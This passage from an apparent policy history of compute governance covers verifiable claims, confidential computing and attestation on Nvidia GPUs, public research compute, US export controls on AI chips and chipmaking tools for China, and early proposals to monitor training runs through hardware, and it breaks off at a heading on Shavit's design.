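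Their other idea was to track the world's computing hardware, much as inspectors track fissile material and chemical plants. They knew of no major public effort to do so. They asked whether games consoles should count, given their large share of all computing power, and whether such monitoring might set off a wasteful race to own the most hardware.

In August 2018 Allan Dafoe, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field. Dafoe listed compute with talent, data, insight and money as inputs that researchers should measure, and asked how a state might restrict access to assets such as compute. His larger concern was how to prevent a race between great powers. Rivals are more likely to keep an agreement if each can check quickly and easily that the others are keeping it, and such checks seemed difficult for AI. The agenda outlines several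 kinds of international agency, from one that only sets safety standards to one that controls the dangerous materials itself, as American planners proposed for nuclear energy in 1946. Dafoe suspected that technical methods could make checking easier, and called for research to find them.

### Verifiable claims

Brundage, Avin and 57 co-authors, including Dafoe, collected such methods in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* in April 2020. AI companies had by then published many ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues wanted companies to make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and for which people can produce evidence and arguments about how likely they are to be true. Unlike "We take privacy seriously", the sentence "Nobody at our company can read the documents you send us for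 translation" is a verifiable claim, provided there is some way to get the evidence.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, inspections and engineering standards rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. It did not ask for mathematical proof. It also acknowledged that the narrowest claims are the easiest to check but often the least interesting. For example, an outsider can test a system's score on one measure of safety far more easily than its safety in general.

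Three of the ten recommendations in the 2020 paper "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" concern hardware, and none of them would have required a company to do anything. The paper recommends that industry and academics develop security features for AI chips, that at least one AI company measure the compute used in a single project in great detail, and that governments fund more computing power for academics so that they can check companies' claims.

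### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer isolated from the rest of the machine. Special circuits and low-level software protect a program and its data, so that even an intruder who controls the operating system cannot easily read or change them. An iPhone stores the face data used to unlock it in an enclave.

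Remote attestation lets someone far away check that an enclave is really there before relying on it. Roughly, the device holds a secret key that ordinary software can't read, computes a short fingerprint of the software it is running, and signs that fingerprint with the key. The distant party checks the signature to confirm that the message came from a genuine device, then compares the fingerprint with the one for the approved software. If anyone has altered even one line of the program, the two fingerprints differ.

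In 2020, specialised AI chips generally lacked the enclaves found in ordinary processors. Brundage and colleagues cite a test in which researchers trained a small image-recognition network inside a CPU enclave. Using the enclave lengthened each pass through the data from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes and lowered the network's final accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%. These losses were small, but nobody trains a leading model on CPUs. Brundage and colleagues feared that chip designers would have to pay for new security work with every generation, and that smaller firms sold too few chips to recover the cost. They saw special promise in a feature guaranteeing that a model would never leave a particular chip.

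Nvidia sells enough chips to recover such costs, and it added enclaves to its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It opened the feature to early users in July 2023 and to customers generally in February 2024, according to the version history in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The industry calls this kind of protection confidential computing because it covers data while a chip is working on it, as well as data in storage or in transit.

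Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains how the system works on the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia burns a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with its own enclave features. Before the customer sends anything secret, Nvidia's attestation service compares signed reports on the GPU and the processor with a list of known good values. If they match, the customer can release the key that decrypts the model. This comes close to what Brundage and colleagues hoped for, since a thief who copies the stored file gets the encrypted model but not the key.

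Confidential computing reduces speed only slightly. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In its own tests on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, output fell by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts. These tests covered only inference, and training places different demands on the connections between chips.

Extending the protection to many chips has been the harder problem. On Blackwell it covers up to eight linked GPUs. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, would cover a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start selling the system in the second half of the year. The rack encrypts the links between 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat called it the first platform to do this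 at rack scale. A leading training run needs thousands of chips, and therefore many racks. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June included a talk on the difficulty of attesting even dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system, and on Nvidia's method for joining several machines.

Industry has therefore carried out the first hardware recommendation, but for a different user. Nertney and Mandakolathur present confidential computing as a way for organisations with sensitive data, such as health or financial records, to use AI without breaking privacy laws. Attestation assures the customer that a rented machine is genuine and unmodified. A regulator could use the same method to learn what a developer is running only if the developer agreed, or was required, to send it the reports. Chip owners can also switch the feature off.

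Confidential computing even works against another of the 2020 proposals. Brundage and colleagues hoped that cloud providers would help detect misuse of AI, but an enclave hides the customer's program from the provider as well. The provider can then judge only by how many chips the customer rents and for how long.

An overseer would also have to guard against the data centre's owner, who has the machines in hand and plenty of time, whereas a bank that rents chips fears hackers and dishonest staff. In October 2025 a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, and used the keys to defeat Nvidia's attestation, which depends on the processor's report as well as the GPU's. Brundage and colleagues had acknowledged that researchers sometimes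 broke enclaves, but thought enclaves were still worthwhile because they forced attackers to take relatively extreme measures. That is enough protection for most commercial customers, but it is less reassuring against a government or a large company that wants to hide a training run.

Later authors have proposed making such features compulsory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the countries making the most advanced chips agree to require the features, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes using hardware to help verify international agreements.

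### Precise accounting of compute

In their second hardware recommendation, Brundage and colleagues called for at least one company to account for as much as it could of the compute used in one project, a fuller count than researchers usually gave. This is difficult because a project may use several kinds of chip and several levels of numerical precision, and it may start from a model that someone else has already trained.

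They saw two uses for such figures beyond comparing research results. An auditor could compare a company's reported use with its capacity. If a company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a period, and it reported 60 for the project under audit, the auditor would know to ask about the other 40. Employees could also see how their company divided its resources, and would be better placed to object.

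The authors nonetheless did not call for mandatory comprehensive reporting. They wrote that accounting costs money and that it was unclear what would count as success. A method might work only for simple projects, or produce numbers that only experts could interpret. They also did not know who should see the figures, since companies have trade secrets and government laboratories have security concerns. They preferred to run a trial first, and praised researchers who voluntarily disclosed their compute use.

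The leading companies have since stopped voluntarily publishing how much compute they use to train their models. The authors wanted to make the published figures more precise, but within a few years there were hardly any left to improve. Relying on voluntary disclosure was reasonable when a typical paper still described how its model was trained. In hindsight, requiring companies to report even rough figures would have been more useful than making voluntary ones more precise.

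The nearest thing to a common standard is now the set of guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 on how developers should estimate training compute under the AI Act. They describe the same two methods that OpenAI used in 2018 and cover some awkward cases, such as compute used to generate artificial training data. But they are meant to establish whether a model passes a legal threshold, and they don't give outsiders access to the figures. Anthropic's recent proposal that developers report how they divide their compute is closer to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind, but it is again voluntary.

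### Public compute for academics

Governments have acted most visibly on the third recommendation. Brundage and colleagues wrote that academics could use public compute to check on industry by building open alternatives to commercial models, testing copies of commercial models on their own machines, running automated tests that need a lot of compute, and repeating a company's work to see whether it took as much compute as the company said.

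In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) names the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the European Union's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, as the main examples of pooled public computing. Britain has a similar scheme.

| Programme | Money | Size | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR pilot, from January 2024 | Existing agency budgets and company donations | Time on government supercomputers and commercial clouds | Several hundred research projects by 2025 |
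| UK AI Research Resource | £300 million announced in 2023 | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge | Academics and the AI Security Institute |
| EU AI Factories | About €10 billion from the EU and member states for 2021–2027 | 19 sites chosen by October 2025; the largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Start-ups, small firms and researchers |

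The American programme began far below its planned size. In January 2023, a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation launched the pilot a year later without that money and relied partly on donations, including $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Brundage and colleagues had warned against this kind of reliance, because company programmes depend on how well the company is doing. Depending on donated computing time is also awkward for academics whose job is to check on the donors.

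Even the largest public supercomputers are small compared with those of a leading company. Isambard-AI and JUPITER use chips of the same generation as the H100. Measured in chips of that generation, xAI's Colossus 2 is about 275 times the size of Isambard-AI and about 60 times the size of JUPITER. Repeating the training of Grok 4 would take 12 days on Colossus 2, two years on JUPITER, and almost nine years on Isambard-AI.

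None of the three programmes has been mainly for checking companies' claims. The European scheme exists largely to help smaller firms build products. The British one comes closest to the 2020 proposal, because the government promised its AI safety body priority access to the new machines for research on the risks of advanced models.

Academics have had some success with open alternatives. Garrido-Merchán cites BigScience, a collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on publicly granted supercomputers. Its best-known model, BLOOM, was trained on a French state supercomputer and released in 2022. Researchers can examine such a model and its training data to learn how language models behave in general, but not to establish whether a company has described its own model truthfully.

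Testing a local copy of a model depends less on compute than on the developer's permission. A university can run and probe a model with a modest number of chips if the company has published the weights. If the company keeps them private, outsiders can test the model only through whatever access the company allows, however much public compute they have. Brundage and colleagues expected that a lack of computing power would often be what held academics back, because they assumed companies would keep publishing most of their research. The leading American companies have not done so.

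In no well-known case have academics used public compute to repeat a company's training run and check its figures, although some companies' claims could be tested this way. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours for less than $6 million, a figure so low that many outsiders doubted it. Isambard-AI could supply that many chip-hours in about three weeks. DeepSeek had published the model and a detailed account of its methods but not the training data, so an academic team would first have had to assemble trillions of words of its own.

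## Semiconductor research for national security and the export controls of 2022

Other researchers were studying how the United States could keep computing power from China. Many of them worked at CSET, which Jason Matheny founded at Georgetown University in January 2019. Matheny had previously run IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. CSET's primer *AI Chips* explained why older chips are a poor substitute for new ones. Its *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* then listed what China had to import to make new chips itself: manufacturing machines, design software, licensed designs and advanced materials.

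The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence came to similar conclusions. Congress had created it in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was a member. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners urged the government to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. They also wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China export licences for the best lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon.

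### Khan and Flynn's argument and its predictions

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) had quantified this idea a year earlier. CSET produced the paper with the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn wanted China to keep buying its most advanced chips from democracies, which could then refuse to sell them for weapons or surveillance. To maintain this dependence, they proposed restricting China's access to the machines that chip factories need.

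Few companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips. In 2019, 94 chipmakers had or planned factories that could make chips at 180 nanometres (nm) or smaller, a level the industry had reached in 1999. Only three had or planned factories for 5 nm, the newest level, which fits far more transistors on a chip. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion, up to 80% of it for equipment. Companies from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90% of the equipment market, and Chinese companies about 2%. Only ASML made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to mass-produce the newest chips.

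Khan and Flynn found that Chinese firms had 15.2% of the world's chip factory capacity measured in wafers, the silicon discs on which factories build chips, but only 3% measured in transistors. They called the 3% China's quality-adjusted share. The average Chinese wafer carried about a fifth as many transistors as the average wafer worldwide. Khan and Flynn calculated that if China lost every production line capable of 45 nm or smaller, its share of wafers would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, and its quality-adjusted share from 3% to 0.2%.

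The fall to 0.2% depends on Khan and Flynn's strong assumption that the many such machines China already owned would wear out and that Chinese engineers could not keep them running without the manufacturers' help. Their precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker. When the United States restricted sales to it in 2018, American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff, and the company stopped work at its new $6 billion factory. But Fujian Jinhua was still installing its machines at the time, so the case is weak evidence of how long an established chipmaker could operate without its suppliers' help.

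Khan and Flynn also explained why China would struggle to build chipmaking machines itself. Its national chip fund had spent at most $1 billion on equipment and materials by 2017, and far more on factories. China had advanced in making chips partly by hiring engineers from Taiwan, but Taiwan had no large equipment industry to recruit from. The people with the right experience were mostly American, Dutch and Japanese, and export controls would make it illegal for them to help.

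Khan and Flynn reasoned that the world would need the same number of chips wherever factories made them. If Chinese factories shrank, factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would expand and buy the equipment makers' machines instead. ASML's chief executive had said much the same in January 2020, after the Dutch government declined to renew a licence to ship an EUV machine to China.

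Their argument implies three predictions that can be checked against later events: Chinese firms would not be able to replace imported machines for the foreseeable future, Chinese factories would not get beyond 7 nm without EUV, and equipment makers would lose little revenue in the long term.

Khan and Flynn advised democracies to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes and to refuse sales only for uses such as weapons and state surveillance. In a footnote, they explained that restricting chip sales might be unwise until equipment controls had limited what Chinese factories could make, because Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to those factories and help them grow. In 2021, CSET likewise advised allies to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses".

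### From CSET to the White House

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) is the fullest public account of how the controls came about. It draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous. By 2021 Matheny, Khan and two other CSET researchers, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, had joined the Biden administration. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on AI, had also joined. They worked at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and at the White House science office.

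This group had instructions to start on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, and Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, backed them. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy and secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The article also describes Khan as helping design the controls, but is less specific about what Buchanan and Matheny did. Matheny left to run the RAND Corporation three months before the rule came out. Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon instead and lost the primary.

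The evidence that people from CSET and the commission wrote the controls includes testimony as well as the resemblance between the papers and the policy. It is less clear how much the papers themselves influenced the controls. Nobody has said publicly that officials relied on Khan and Flynn's figures, or who first proposed extending the plan from machines to AI chips.

Much of the policy also came from the first Trump administration, which had pressed the Dutch government to stop the EUV sale. In 2019 it put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers that need a licence for American technology. Suppliers responded that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere with American technology. The rule stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei.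 McGuire told The Wire China that researchers had found a chokepoint and that the Trump administration had shown how the government could use it.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

According to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China Semiconductor Standoff*, Sullivan said on 16 September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible" and that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough. The commission had recommended that smaller lead eighteen months earlier.

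Three weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, and officials would normally refuse to grant one. Through the foreign direct product rule, the requirement also covered chips that TSMC made in Taiwan.

The rule also restricted a range of chipmaking machines and any American goods bound for a Chinese factory making advanced chips. Under the rule, a factory was advanced if it made processors at 16 nm or below, working memory at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. The rule barred Americans, including permanent residents, from helping such factories. According to the Atlantic Council, hundreds of engineers promptly left their posts at China's leading chipmakers.

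US officials imposed the controls before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join, so Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling to China. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and the officials wanted the rule in place before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022 they had privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls in January 2023. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan's government could accept losing profits in China but not a conflict with the United States.

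The Japan Times (2023) reported that some officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council also hoped the rule would work as arms control. They thought a chip shortage might slow China's work on AI weapons and give governments time to agree on rules for them. AI governance researchers such as Dafoe had also hoped for such agreements, but wanted to reach them through mutual inspection.

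The rule departed from Khan and Flynn's advice by restricting chips for every Chinese buyer, including civilian ones. Officials explained why in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which responded to public comments. They said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on civilian technology, had made it much harder to tell which sales were purely civilian. The same data-centre chip can be used to train a shopping assistant and later to simulate weapons. The difficulty of identifying civilian sales is a serious objection to Khan and Flynn's plan, which depends on sellers knowing who will use a chip and for what.

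Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's 2025 AI plan, doubts that the military was ever the main concern. He told The Wire China that the Chinese army would get the chips it needed anyway, and that the controls were really about economic competition. Khan has come to defend the chip limits. Asked in 2025 about a slowed-down version of a newer Nvidia chip, he said that selling unlimited numbers of it would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

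### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The 2022 rule required an export licence for an AI chip only if the chip met two thresholds. It had to score at least 4,800 for processing speed and be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Exporters calculated the score by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation.

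Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by the bit length gives 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion, which gives the same result (624 × 8 = 4,992). Its link speed is exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so officials had evidently set both thresholds to cover it.

A month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second. It calculated just as fast as the A100 and needed no licence. In 2023 Nvidia followed it with the H800, a similarly modified H100. The H100's performance score is about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Slower links matter most when thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly exchange results, but skilled engineers can reduce the delay. DeepSeek trained V3, whose low reported cost caused surprise, on 2,048 H800s, using software that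 hid much of this delay.

Officials argued for months about where to put a new limit. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, and the White House and three other agencies overruled it. The revision of 17 October 2023 dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was now enough on its own. Exporters had complained that nobody had defined an "operation", and officials replaced the old score with total processing performance (TPP):

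TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The factor of 2 is there because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. The A100 performs 156 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, and 2 × 156 × 16 is again 4,992. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest result counts.

Officials also expected companies to get around a limit on single chips by selling many smaller ones, so they added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Companies could sell chips in a second band, below these limits, to China after notifying the government, unless officials objected. A data-centre chip fell into this band if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density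 of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It was just over 1% below the first of these limits, on TPP, and about 10% below the second, on density, so it needed neither a licence nor a notice.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | TPP per mm² | Under the October 2022 rule | Under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
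| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Would have needed no licence | No licence |

The H20 calculates at only 15% of the speed of an H100, so it is poorly suited to training. But it has more memory than the original H100 and reads from it about a fifth faster. When a language model writes an answer one token at a time, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so the H20 is good at inference. TPP does not account for memory, and the H20 needed no export licence until April 2025.

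Nvidia's revenue in China nearly tripled from 2022 to 2024, according to The Wire China, although China's share of its total fell from 21% to 13% because sales elsewhere grew faster. Precise limits make a rule easy to obey but also give chip designers an exact target. Thea Kendler, who oversaw the export controls at BIS, said officials had to keep updating them because their information kept changing.

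The 2023 revision was also meant to stop sales to China through other countries. It required a licence to sell chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company received them, and extended the requirement to many countries from which chips might reach China.

### What Chinese factories can make without EUV

China has no working commercial EUV machines, so its chipmakers use an older method, immersion lithography, which shines deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. A single exposure cannot print the finest parts of a 7 nm chip, so the factory splits the pattern into several and prints them one after another. This takes longer and causes more defects. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, was doing the same by 2022. In August 2023 Huawei put a 7 nm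 SMIC processor into a new phone, which surprised many in Washington.

SMIC has since improved the process but has not moved far beyond it. Analysts took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor from SMIC's latest production line. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that its transistors are more densely packed than before but that the process is still 7 nm-class and well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. Terms such as "7 nm" are now marketing labels rather than measurements, so nobody can say exactly where the predicted limit lies. But six years after Khan and Flynn's prediction, SMIC has stalled at about the level they expected. TSMC has meanwhile gone from making 5 nm chips in 2020 to making 2 nm chips.

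They were further off about China's existing factories. SMIC is having its best year instead of shrinking for lack of machines and repairs. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company's second-quarter revenue was 36.1% higher than a year before and that its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity. Third-quarter revenue rose to $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from customers in China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Most of this revenue comes from ordinary chips, so it is a better guide to the company's health than to China's supply of AI processors.

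Khan and Flynn predicted the fall to 0.2% for a policy that nobody adopted. They wanted the three governments to refuse almost all licences for immersion machines as well as EUV machines, and assumed that the manufacturers would stop repairing the machines already in China. But the Netherlands restricted only the more advanced immersion machines, from September 2023, and Dutch and Japanese companies could do repairs that American companies could not.

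China's supply of AI chips is tight. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told Congress that China could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, together they would have had less than a seventh of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. China's chip designers now compete for the same production lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that SMIC's limited capacity holds back China's attempt to replace Nvidia more than any weakness in design. Some of the AI chips Huawei has sold as its own came from Taiwan, because Huawei obtained a large stock of processors from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC stopped the shipments in 2024.

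Huawei expects its Ascend 960DT processor to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). But a finished design does not give SMIC more capacity to produce it.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. BIS restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a memory shortage would limit Huawei's output more than a processor shortage. Ma reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has since begun mass production with its fifth-generation technology. The two products it announced are low-power memory chips of the kind used in phones, so CXMT has made progress in the underlying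 technology but has not yet shown that it can supply high-bandwidth memory in quantity.

The United States restricted chip sales to China while chipmaking machines were still arriving there, which had the effect that Khan and Flynn had warned of. Chinese AI companies that could not freely buy from Nvidia turned to domestic chip designers. Those designers turned to SMIC, which James describes as the only company in China able to make 7 nm chips for them, and SMIC has raised its prices. The Bureau of Industry and Security had seen the risk, and its officials wrote in its 2023 rule that the controls might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers.

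The chip ban was not necessarily a mistake. It denied Chinese developers a great deal of computing power when they could not have replaced it domestically, and a ban on chipmaking equipment would have taken far longer to have any effect. But the chip ban also gave SMIC customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and SMIC could serve them because it had been able to buy so many foreign machines.

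### China's own lithography machines

China now makes many of its own chipmaking machines but very few for lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese companies outsell the American firm KLA in machines that etch patterns into a wafer or deposit thin layers on it. This is a modest achievement, because KLA mainly sells inspection machines. Chinese companies make about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

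Chinese companies started producing immersion lithography machines of their own design in 2026. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. Huawei has organised much of the effort, paying lithography suppliers and connecting them with chipmakers such as SMIC (Li, 2026, *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*). But the best-known Chinese machine contains lenses from the German company Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML, according to a Financial Times investigation described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). A machine that needs such lenses does not make China independent, and it suggests that export controls on parts may work better than controls on finished machines. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan recommended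 controls on parts.

China is much further behind in EUV. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was working on it, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A prototype already exists, but James reports that it has not produced any chips. Also in October, a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt light source for EUV machines, with 90% of its parts from China. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use them for mass production. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the Chinese light source three to five years from mass production, and it is only one component of an EUV machine.

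Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, used ASML's history to estimate how long China's remaining progress would take. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. They expect China to produce immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. China could get there sooner, since it has ASML's example to follow and the state pays much of the cost. Immersion production started a month after the forecast came out, but this does not contradict the forecast because five machines a year is far from commercial scale.

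Khan and Flynn were therefore right about lithography for at least six years, and probably longer for EUV. They were too pessimistic about China's prospects in other equipment, perhaps because they judged those prospects by the Chinese government's low spending on machines at the time.

### Equipment makers' revenue and the MATCH Act

Equipment makers did not lose revenue in China after 2022, because Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy whatever they still could. BIS had refused to give six months' notice of its rule because it feared stockpiling, but the Dutch government took eleven months to bring in its own controls. China accounted for 14% of ASML's sales in 2022, 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. American firms also did well. One person familiar with their lobbying told The Wire China that letting them keep so much Chinese business "may actually have been a mistake".

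China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen to about a fifth this year, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The AI boom has meanwhile brought ASML many orders from elsewhere, much as Khan and Flynn's argument required. But these customers are buying because they want more chips for AI, not because Chinese factories have closed. The prediction of little lasting loss has not really been tested, since no government has cut equipment makers off from China.

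Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), would press allies to restrict sales and maintenance of advanced chipmaking machines for China. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) adds that the bill covers immersion machines, including support for those already delivered, and gives allies 150 days to bring their rules into line. If they do not, the United States could extend its own controls to their companies' machines. These are largely the measures that Khan and Flynn proposed in 2020, including an end to repairs.

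IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML argues that a ban would speed up China's development of its own machines. Khan and Flynn raised the same objection to restricting chips, but thought it did not apply to equipment because China was so far from being able to make any. The objection is stronger now that China has its own immersion machines in production and Huawei is organising the suppliers. But five machines a year could not replace those that Chinese factories import, let alone the ones they would lose as repairs stopped.

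The Netherlands objects to the MATCH Act because it wants to decide what Dutch companies export. Members of its parliament wrote to Congress in early December to warn that the bill could weaken the technological lead it is meant to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported. The Dutch trade minister then arranged talks in Washington. Supporters have tied the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, expects enough support for further limits on China but considers the Act too broad as written and says it may have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

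## Proposals to monitor training runs through chips, 2021–2023

Export controls determine who can buy advanced chips, but they don't reveal what the buyers compute and don't apply to domestic developers. While US officials were preparing the 2022 export rule, a few researchers were working on ways for a regulator or a rival government to use the chips themselves to detect large training runs. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had only called for research and trials. By March 2023, there was a design that included a way to calculate how many chips an inspector would have to check.

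### From monitoring AI to monitoring compute

Governments kept learning about deepfakes and biased face recognition after companies had released them, although researchers had been publishing on the techniques for years. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments measure AI continuously instead of calling in experts after each surprise. Most of the measurements they proposed did not involve hardware. They pointed to the US standards agency NIST, which had tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems in 2019 and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. They wanted governments to run such tests all the time and follow research papers and benchmark scores.

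Whittlestone and Clark listed compute as one of several inputs to monitor, along with data, talent and money. Their reason for monitoring compute was that language models improve predictably as developers use more of it, so a government that knew where large amounts were in use would know early which companies were likely to produce highly capable systems. This would use compute to identify particular developers, whereas OpenAI had used it in 2018 to describe the progress of a whole field.

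Beyond suggesting that governments estimate compute from published papers, the paper did not say how they would get the numbers, and it explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. That limit was reasonable in 2021, but it left governments without a source once the leading companies stopped publishing the details. The paper also predicted that if governments did not build the capacity to monitor AI development, others would do so, and the best public record of training compute does now come from Epoch AI rather than a government.

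A few weeks later, Lennart Heim narrowed the subject to compute in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum based on about 300 hours of work during a summer fellowship at Stanford. Heim had trained as an electrical engineer and wanted more people in AI safety to become hardware experts. The series estimated from 45 systems that training compute had doubled every 6.2 months since 2012, an early sign of the slower trend that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published the next year. It also called for researchers to disclose the compute behind every published model, if necessary as a condition of publication.

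The third post, *Compute governance and conclusions*, presented compute governance as a subfield of its own. Heim's reasons, taken from a list of research ideas by Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier, were that chips need space and energy and that their supply chain is concentrated. Heim added that people in the field agreed more about what to do with compute, which they wanted to keep from less cautious developers, than about what to do with talent, ideas or data. In a footnote, Heim thought it somewhat likely that within the next decades governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly, as they did within a year, and might even classify it as a weapon.

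Keeping compute from less cautious developers requires someone to decide which developers are less cautious, and it does nothing about a developer who seemed cautious and then broke the rules. To detect such violations, a regulator needs evidence about individual training runs.

### Shavit's design

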